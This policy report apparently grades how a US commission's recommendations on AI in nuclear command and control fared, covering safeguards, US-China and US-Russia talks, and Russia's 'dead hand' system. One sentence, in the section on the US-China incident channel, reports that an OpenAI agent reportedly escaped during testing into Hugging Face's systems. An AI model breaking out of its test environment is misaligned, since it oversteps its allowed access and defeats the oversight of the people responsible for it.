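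Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979, officers contacted the sensor sites directly and learned that the sites had detected no missiles. Software that got its data only from the computer with the tape could not have discovered the mistake, but with its own connection to each sensor site it could have done so within seconds, perhaps faster than the officers did. The number of data sources therefore matters less than whether one fault can corrupt them all.

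### How dangerous are these uses?

Lin does not oppose AI in nuclear operations. He thinks the most important debates concern uses that fall between letting a computer decide on a launch, which he calls absurd, and using autocomplete in a report, which bothers nobody. He proposes six tests for these uses. The more tests a use passes, the more sense it makes, although Lin warns against adding the results up into a score. The table applies the tests to two uses. Lin himself gives predictive maintenance, replacing parts shortly before they fail, as an example of low risk.

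| Lin's test | Predictive maintenance | Fusing warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | In part, for example in driverless cars |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| People can check the output against known facts | Yes | For missile launches, which are common; not for nuclear attacks |
| The system still works without the AI | Usually | Only if crews keep the original displays and know how to use them |
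| People can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Before a launch, but hardly afterward |

Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons remain reliable, looking at matters such as their finances, conduct and drug use. AI could search this large body of information and flag problems for a person to review. It could also help keep intruders out by recognizing authorized staff, for instance by the way they walk. These uses would make an unauthorized launch less likely. They would not help a president decide whether a warning was real, although the fault-detecting software Agahi describes might.

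Long makes the best case for AI in early warning itself. The present system is already highly automated and can produce false alarms, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. He judges the risk of an AI false alarm to be "likely modest" compared with the existing risk. He bases this on expert judgment rather than measurement. Even if he is right about the number of false alarms, officers might find an AI's errors harder to recognize.

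Experts at the two Federation of American Scientists meetings did not fully agree about using AI for early warning. Participants in the 2025 workshop counted it among the low-stakes uses, at least for the older kind of AI. The report of the second meeting, which had more than 60 participants in February 2026, notes that using AI to integrate data from warning sites could increase the risk of accidental error. Both groups were more worried about AI that advises decision-makers. The 2025 participants knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging where to add AI to nuclear command. They also thought that much of the system was too old to run modern AI, and that this gave the government time to set rules.

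In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their article from two years earlier on the opportunities and risks of nuclear AI. They found that it was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. They welcomed China's 2024 commitment to human control as a valuable first step, though much remained to be done.

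This is reassuring about software inside the nuclear system, but less so about the route that worries Shanahan, which runs through intelligence analysis. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest there, and a president would read the results in a crisis. Strategic Command's commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

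### What safeguards would cost

Most critics now want rules for the steps before the decision. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a November feature in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A second feature in the same issue covers ways to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The association is also working with a Berkeley research lab and a European think tank on European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project that aims to produce a list of specific options.

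The association's director has already suggested several. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposed physically disconnecting warning software from launch systems and keeping AI out of nuclear target selection. He also revived the Commission's idea of automated tripwires. In September, his *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) added regular reports by the nuclear-armed states and independent audits. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) similarly argues for periodic independent reviews of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use.

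These proposals carry no price tags, but each would require governments to give something up.

| Safeguard | What it would guard against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate satellite and radar displays that bypass the AI | One fault or bias affecting every source | Duplicate equipment, more training, and time spent resolving disagreements |
| No connection between warning AI and launch systems (Kimball) | A false alarm that triggers a launch directly | Slower transmission, and harder integration of nuclear and conventional networks |
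| No AI in nuclear target selection (Kimball) | Flawed strike options that look authoritative | Fewer new options in a crisis |
| Special tests for nuclear AI (Federation of American Scientists) | False alarms, hacking, and poor teamwork between crews and software | Delays, secure test facilities, and new tests after updates |
| Independent reviews (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | Weaknesses that operators have missed | Wider access to some of the government's most closely held secrets |
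| Disclosure of generative AI in assessments (Shanahan) | Hidden influence on advice to leaders | Extra record-keeping across many agencies |
| No reliance on prompt launch (Kimball) | Decisions made before anyone can check a warning | A greater risk of losing land-based missiles in an attack |

The limit on targeting would be hard to define. Long points out that machine learning already helps process the satellite images that much US targeting depends on. He thinks this may reduce mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A strict ban could therefore remove a useful check, while a loose one might permit nearly everything except the final choice of target.

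Testing would have to cover people as well as software. The 2026 report recommends evaluating crews and AI together under realistic conditions, including deliberate attempts to deceive the system. For example, testers could feed the software a false attack and measure how many officers reject it. The military could not fully reproduce a real crisis, but it would at least learn whether its crews usually catch the AI's mistakes. The report also recommends new tests and fresh approval before a tool built for one purpose, such as maintenance, is used for a more sensitive one.

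Separate displays would be easier to plan now than to add later. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired its last two missile warning satellites of a 1970s design in 2026 as it prepared to introduce a new system. If the designers send all the new data through one AI program, crews may lose the independent check without anyone deciding to remove it.

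AI would give leaders little extra time in a surprise attack, although its supporters often hope for more. Perfect software could save almost all of the three minutes that warning crews may need for a first assessment, but it could not make the radars detect the missiles sooner. The 2025 participants also feared that quick answers from AI would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would use up the time saved. A panelist at the 2026 meeting argued that slowness is useful because it leaves time for diplomacy.

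Giving up prompt launch would give a president far more time. A president who did not have to save the land-based missiles could wait until warheads had landed or failed to arrive, and rely on submarines to retaliate. Lin points out that removing land-based missiles would end the pressure to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to remove them. The military would lose a fast response that it values, and adversaries might see the United States as weaker. This is probably the hardest safeguard to adopt politically, but it is the only one here that would protect a president from a convincing false alarm even if every other check had failed.

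### What the Commission's rule protects against

The rule would prevent a launch that no person had ordered. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch, although the "dead hand" plan of Lowther and McGiffin came close. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand over that decision, and that AI instead raises the danger through arms races, miscalculation and speed. If so, the rule addresses one of the less likely routes to an accidental nuclear war.

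The rule is still worth having. It lets a person refuse, and in 1983 a person's doubts may have prevented a disaster. But Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with radars that showed no missiles, and the American officers in 1979 could call the sensor sites. A future president could satisfy the Commission's rule without either kind of evidence. The Pentagon's 2022 promise also covers the steps that inform the president, but an officer might meet it by simply approving the software's conclusion.

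## What became of the proposed dialogue with China?

A president who doubted a warning of Chinese missiles could also check it by asking the Chinese government. In 2021 the two countries had telephone links but no regular talks in which officials could explain how their forces worked and what might start a war by mistake. The Commission wanted the United States to set up such talks and include AI as a topic.

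NSCAI asked the State and Defense Departments to create an "equivalent meaningful dialogue" with China, modeled on the Strategic Security Dialogue between the United States and Russia. In the Russian talks, officials from several departments tried to correct misunderstandings about nuclear weapons and other threats. The talks with China would include military, diplomatic and security officials from both sides. American delegates would explain how unsafe AI systems could cause inadvertent escalation, and stress the need for rigorous testing. Each side would also say where it thought a conventional war might escalate quickly, so that the other could better predict its reactions. The talks might later lead to a standing dialogue on confidence-building measures, practical steps such as hotlines that make it harder to misread another country.

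NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), the blueprint for Chapter 9 of the commission's report, also proposed a separate dialogue with China on science and technology. The State Department would lead it, and topics would include climate change, public health, data and intellectual property. The security dialogue would be the "primary forum" for AI weapons. The commissioners wanted to keep the two dialogues apart so that political quarrels elsewhere in the relationship would not disrupt talks about escalation. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments instead discussed AI alongside trade.

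### Why China had held back

The Commission wrote that China had resisted a security dialogue for nearly a decade, which slightly oversimplified the history. US and Chinese officials met in a Strategic Security Dialogue between 2011 and 2016, and the two countries' top diplomats and defense officials held a broader dialogue in 2017 and 2018. But these meetings covered many subjects and never became detailed nuclear talks like those between Washington and Moscow.

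China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and secrecy helps protect them. American planners could more easily plan a first strike if they knew exactly how many there were, where they were and how orders reached them. Chinese officials say the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first, and in 2020 they turned down an American invitation to join its arms control talks with Russia. Some Chinese strategists also distrust crisis arrangements in general because they fear that US ships and aircraft would operate more boldly near China if an accident were less likely to lead to war.

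The Commission thought China's attitude to talks on military AI was changing. In an endnote, the commissioners wrote that Chinese experts had taken an active part in several Track II dialogues over the previous year, "potentially signaling a desire" for official talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have held one of these dialogues since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, introduced the group's work at a public event in January 2025, according to Brookings (2025).

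This was a reasonable inference, because Chinese scholars probably could not have kept attending without official approval. But Beijing gave up little by approving, since it could learn how Americans thought about military AI without committing itself to anything. The Commission also had a reason for doubt from the Track II talks, where Chinese participants hesitated to say that their government would promise human control of nuclear launch.

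China and the United States did not agree to official AI talks until 32 months after the Commission's final report. In August 2022, China canceled several military dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Chinese officials would not take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. That July, CNAS (2023) acknowledged "persistent challenges" with crisis arrangements but still urged the United States to negotiate on military AI and make the subject a "fundamental pillar" of its nuclear diplomacy with China.

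### Eight meetings, 2023 to 2026

The two governments discussed AI at levels ranging from a working delegation to the presidents. The table shows who took part, whether the governments issued a joint text, and whether their accounts connected AI with nuclear weapons.

| Meeting | Main participants | Joint text | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi | No, separate accounts | No AI pledge |
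| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; a delegation led by China's Foreign Ministry | No, separate accounts | Not mentioned |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | No, but matching wording | Yes: human control over the decision to use them |
| Busan, South Korea, October 2025 | Presidents Trump and Xi | No, separate accounts | No AI pledge |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | No, separate accounts | No AI pledge reported |
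| New York, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | None reported | Not mentioned |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | No, separate statements | Only Iran's nuclear program |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | None reported | Not mentioned in Bessent's account |

At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which the White House said were meant to address the risks of advanced systems. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, though some newspapers had predicted one. The presidents also agreed to resume the military dialogues that China had broken off in 2022, where officers would discuss ships and aircraft separately from the civilian talks on AI.

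On November 6, 2023, the heads of arms control at the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry met in Washington for the two countries' first nuclear arms control talks in years. These talks came closer to the Commission's idea than the AI talks did, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. By the US account, China had not yet accepted the rule on human control. On May 2, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, had said that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to the rule and had invited China and Russia to do the same.

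The Geneva talks did not produce that commitment. The White House said afterward that its delegates had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China wanted to discuss access to technology, which the Americans had said beforehand was not up for negotiation. In September 2024, China also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the summit on military AI in South Korea, although the text included a commitment to human control.

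Two months later, after Xi met Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments announced that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also said that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. This was China's first such commitment, and it came from its president, although the Commission had asked only for a statement. Because China also published the sentence, it can't later dismiss it as an American interpretation.

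The Lima wording is closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Pentagon's 2022 policy, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that inform or execute it. Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the principle an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

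The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks, and Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. The next meeting between the presidents, in Busan, was mostly about commerce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) set out Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, critical minerals, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market. In its own account of the meeting, China named AI as a promising field for cooperation.

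### AI joins the trade talks

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent's description of the plan, under which the two countries would agree on good practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models. This is a real danger, but the Commission's concern was escalation. A shared enemy gives both governments a reason to cooperate, whereas talks on escalation require each to discuss how its own weapons might go wrong.

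The presidents also endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the two countries define it differently. The Council also said that the new Board of Trade seemed to leave AI and military technology "outside the room," along with Taiwan and advanced chips.

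In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes the event as consultations on economic and trade issues and gives AI one sentence at the end. The participants it names are the officials who negotiate tariffs, and it mentions neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese military.

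Xi then visited Washington. The two governments published separate statements, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists two agreements that bear on the Commission's request:

- The governments would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with a dialogue on AI due in November.
- Their militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. China's Foreign Ministry announced this in a one-page statement with few details.

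The dialogue the Commission proposed would have covered both items, but the agreement on AI did not obviously involve the armed forces, and the reported terms of the military agreement did not mention AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between the presidents could.

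Trump was less enthusiastic about limits on the technology itself. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, though the new name doesn't clarify which military systems an agreement would cover.

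The incident channel seems to be meant for accidents with advanced AI models. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that it would let each country alert the other to serious incidents. In a recent example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the people who contained it had help from an open Chinese model. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In the patrol boat example, neither country could be sure that a drifting boat counted as an AI incident.

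### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said in his speech that the meeting would advance the new AI dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command." The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

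His account is in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, which quotes no Chinese official and no agreed text. Bessent put the agreement in three ways during the interview, and each would forbid something different:

| Bessent's description | What it would cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes | Every use of AI in combat, including small ones | How much the person has to do |
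| AI should not be autonomous in major military actions | Large attacks | Small autonomous attacks, and what counts as major |
| Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved | The start of a large operation | Everything that machines do after it starts |

Taken literally, the broadest version would probably ban weapons that both countries want. US policy allows a weapon to select and attack targets by itself if commanders have used appropriate judgment in deploying it. If Trump had given that up, the Pentagon would have had to change its rules on autonomous weapons. The two narrower versions are more plausible, but they would do little about inadvertent escalation, which can begin with something much smaller than a major operation, such as a single shot.

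A nuclear strike would be a major military action by any definition, so all three versions seem to cover it. But they require less than the Lima sentence, in which the presidents affirmed human *control* over the *decision*. A person can be "involved" by approving a recommendation in seconds. Lima therefore remains the stronger nuclear commitment, even though Shenzhen covers more kinds of weapon. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly withdrawn the Lima statement.

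### How Chinese officials and scholars see it

China's official position has moved toward human control in general terms. Shen Jian, its ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and increase the risk of miscalculation, and that weapons should remain under human control. A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to keep AI "always under human control." China's Foreign Ministry has a Department of Arms Control that handles AI together with nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies divide this work, so a Chinese official who wants to discuss it may not know whom to call.

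Chinese leaders also want the military benefits of AI. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role to a key one. His example was the AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. A government that draws this lesson has a reason to avoid rules that would slow its own forces.

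Chinese officials prefer a different promise, not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers make it to one another. The United States has always refused to make this promise. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is asking for a modest promise about who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons while keeping the right to start a nuclear war.

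These promises address different dangers, because a no-first-use promise limits when a country may use nuclear weapons, while human control limits who may decide to use them. Suppose a Chinese warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. A no-first-use policy would not prevent a launch, because China's leaders would believe they were retaliating, but a person who checked the warning might prevent it. Human control would not stop a president who deliberately used nuclear weapons first, which is the danger China's promise addresses. For several years, the Pentagon has reported that China is building the ability to fire back before enemy warheads land. If so, false alarms are becoming a bigger problem for China too, and it has more reason to value the American rule of human control.

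Each government also suspects the other's reasons for talking. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks in September because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. In May, Bessent had said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Both explanations imply that the other side will use an agreement to catch up or to slow its rival down. China also says that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, by which it mainly means American limits on chips.

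Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that helps run the Track II dialogue, criticized both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had asked for technical talks without stating a clear agenda, which left the Americans to shape much of it. She advised both sides to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again on November 16, but the presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later.

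Xiao thinks the clearest opportunity for early cooperation is preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. She also proposes discussing malfunctions of advanced models and AI's effects on society, such as job losses, where she thinks the two governments could most easily show goodwill. She warns that one country might mistake another's AI failure for an attack and retaliate, but her list of early topics includes neither nuclear command nor autonomous weapons. If Beijing thinks similarly, it wants to build trust on civilian questions first, whereas the Commission wanted to begin with military ones.

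### Proposals from the Track II talks

The Brookings-Tsinghua group has met far more often than the officials. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, about one every six months, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings and others from the two delegations had already written about military uses of AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026).

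Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. Her proposal fills a gap in the Lima statement, which concerns the use of nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that disabled China's early warning network would fall outside that statement, but Chinese leaders might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

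Jiang proposed that neither country should let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack a nuclear command system, and asked for protection of energy, finance and health care networks. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two governments could not use the term for very different levels of automation. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen agreement show why a shared definition matters.

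Jiang also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents. He imagined a defensive program in one country responding automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened. Over a hotline, officials could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that they were still investigating it. The hotline comes closer to the Commission's concern than the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, because it would connect the two militaries.

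Experience suggests that China might not answer a hotline. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, cited the balloon incident of 2023 and said that lower-ranking officers cannot respond until the top leadership has agreed on a position, "which may take days if not longer." An AI incident might leave the other side only minutes to respond. A hotline could still help if each government authorized its duty officers in advance to send a basic message, such as "this was not ordered, and we are investigating." Xiao suggested starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which would be easier to set up.

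A separate group, convened by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy in New York, focused more on the circumstances in which an accident might happen. Its participants widely agreed that Taiwan was the most dangerous flashpoint between the two countries, and NCAFP (2026) described uncertainty itself as a strategic risk. Chinese participants objected strongly to American arms sales to Taiwan. The same dispute ended the official arms control talks in 2024, so a crisis over Taiwan could cut off communication when the two governments most needed it.

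By mid-September 2026, neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals.

### A grade for the dialogue

The Commission's recommendation on China is *partly adopted*. The two governments have held official talks on AI, and in 2026 they agreed to a new dialogue and an incident channel. But they have not created a standing security dialogue in which military, diplomatic and security officials discuss how AI could cause a war. The Geneva delegations met only once. The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations, and most of what the governments have announced concerns advanced models rather than weapons. The recommendation rates higher than *attempted* because the Lima statement was an agreed result on AI and nuclear weapons, though a stricter grader could argue that the talks are about a different subject. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December,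 and the memorandum between the two militaries could still bring the arrangement closer to what the Commission described.

The commissioners may have been wrong to think that security talks would be safer if kept apart from other business. The arms control talks of 2023 were separate from trade and from the AI dialogue, and China still suspended them over Taiwan. The trade channel has survived tariffs and new chip restrictions, probably because both governments need it for their economies. Bessent and He, who lead it, also have direct access to their presidents. But neither man is responsible for nuclear forces, and negotiators could end up trading commitments on human control of nuclear weapons for concessions on chips or soybeans.

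The separate request to seek a Chinese commitment to human authorization of nuclear use is graded *adopted* for China alone. Biden's officials publicly pressed for the commitment, and Xi made it. It cannot be verified, as the Commission expected, and it came without the campaign of condemnation that the commissioners had held in reserve.

The Commission probably had little influence on these events. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began 17 months before the final report, and the Commission itself used Track II talks as evidence. The leaders discussed AI at Woodside a year after ChatGPT's release had made it a subject for heads of state. American officials pressing China for a nuclear commitment cited the promise the United States had made with Britain and France in 2022. The Commission did identify the right request early, when Chinese experts were still reluctant to discuss it.

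## What became of the proposed talks with Russia and the commitments sought from other nuclear states?

The United States already had a nuclear dialogue with Russia in 2021, the Strategic Security Dialogue, so the Commission asked only that the effect of AI on crisis stability be added to its agenda. The Commission noted that the two governments had recently used the dialogue to discuss emerging technologies and space as well as nuclear weapons. Within a year of the report, Russia had invaded Ukraine and the dialogue was over.

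### Three meetings, then none

Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on June 16, 2021, and agreed to relaunch the talks as the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the delegations, which met on July 28 and September 30. At the second meeting they set up two working groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects."

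The group on capabilities was the natural place to discuss AI, since its title could cover almost anything that might upset the nuclear balance. The State Department's accounts of the two meetings do not mention AI, but they are only a few sentences long and the talks were confidential, so an American delegate may have raised it. The third meeting, on January 10, 2022, dealt with Russian troops near Ukraine and Russia's demands on NATO. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

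In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered to resume nuclear arms control talks with Russia without preconditions. He also suggested that the five recognized nuclear powers agree to keep a "human in the loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. Russia turned down the bilateral talks in January 2024, citing American support for Ukraine.

New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup as key obstacles to an extension. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, cites an estimate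 that China's arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025.

The treaty had no rules on AI, and its inspectors counted missiles and warheads, but its loss still matters for false alarms. An officer who knows from routine notifications where Russia bases its missiles, and which ones have moved, can check an alert from the warning software against that information. The United States now has to rely more on satellites and on intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is quickly adopting AI.

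Some contact has resumed. As the treaty expired, the US military command in Europe announced that the two countries would restore high-level talks between their armed forces. Trump, Putin and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and issued a declaration of four short points, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point, they promised a dialogue "on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. The other points concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court.

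The three presidents did not mention AI in the declaration or set out any steps toward the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed during the same summit on human involvement in military decisions, but the declaration did not extend that agreement to Russia. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. If the omission was deliberate, the United States could use the new dialogue to discuss the Commission's topic with Russia and China together.

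### The dead hand

The real name of the "dead hand" system that worried the Commission is Perimeter. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s, when its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order. Most public knowledge of it comes from a few former Soviet officers and engineers, above all Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system. Journalist Nicholas Thompson described it in *Wired* in 2009, drawing largely on Yarynich:

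1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether its links to the military's General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
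5. If those officers decide to fire, they launch special rockets that fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore had to act at the beginning and near the end. Automatic equipment, possibly software, determined whether an attack had taken place and whether the leaders were still alive, and delivered the final order without needing crews at each missile. This would satisfy the Commission's rule but probably not the Pentagon's broader 2022 promise.

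Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard because a Soviet leader who suspected a false warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The design supports him in one respect: Perimeter looked for explosions on the ground, so the false satellite warning that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 could not have triggered it by itself. The automated system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would have responded to signs of an attack before any warhead landed, when the evidence is weaker.

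The human decision at the end still gave little protection against error. The officers in the bunker would have known that the sensors indicated explosions and that headquarters was not answering, but they would have had few means of checking either, and they would probably have believed that their country had just been destroyed. An officer might have refused to fire out of conscience, but he was unlikely to refuse because he had found a fault in the sensors.

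Yarynich had direct knowledge of Perimeter, and his account is detailed and widely accepted. But some other former Soviet officials described a more automatic version, and outsiders have never inspected the system. Its present condition is even less certain. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, and a retired chief of staff of the same forces said in 2018 that it had been improved, but both men had a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain. None of these accounts shows that Russia has added modern AI.

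Perimeter, known as the "dead hand," has also figured in a public threat. In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump of it during an online quarrel. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. Medvedev could not order a launch, and he may only have wanted attention. Still, the exchange resembled the experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz in which Russia uses an automated launch system to frighten others, and the United States responded by moving forces rather than backing down.

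### What Russia has said

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the Russian president. The Commission quoted a similar sentence from the American handbook as existing US policy. Russia has not, however, issued a statement that excludes AI from the decision. When the UN General Assembly took note of such statements in December 2025, it listed the United States, China, France and Britain and urged others to follow.

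Russian diplomats have argued for years that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. If Russia applied that position to nuclear weapons, it could say that humans are in control without disclosing what role they play.

Russia may have reasons for its silence other than wanting a machine to make launch decisions. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. The Russian government may not want to answer questions about Perimeter. It may see the promise as something to trade, since it has refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. Or it may find the uncertainty useful, because a threat of automatic retaliation is weaker once a state has denied having such a system. These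 motives need different responses, and a general appeal for responsible behavior addresses none of them.

### Talks among the five recognized nuclear powers

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have held their own nuclear talks, known as the P5 process, since 2010. On January 3, 2022, seven weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, their leaders jointly stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Each country also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. That is the nearest Russia has come to a shared commitment on the Commission's subject. An automated launch would arguably count as unintended, but a government that had deliberately built an automated system could disagree.

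The P5 states have good reason to discuss AI. The executive summary of *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind could push them to race to install AI in command systems before anyone has verified that it is reliable. But in *The Potential of the P5 Process*, former US diplomat Countryman (2025) accused all five of ignoring their legal obligation to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The P5 process is also a weak forum. It meets infrequently, and the officials who attend are deputy ministers or technical experts, never heads of state.

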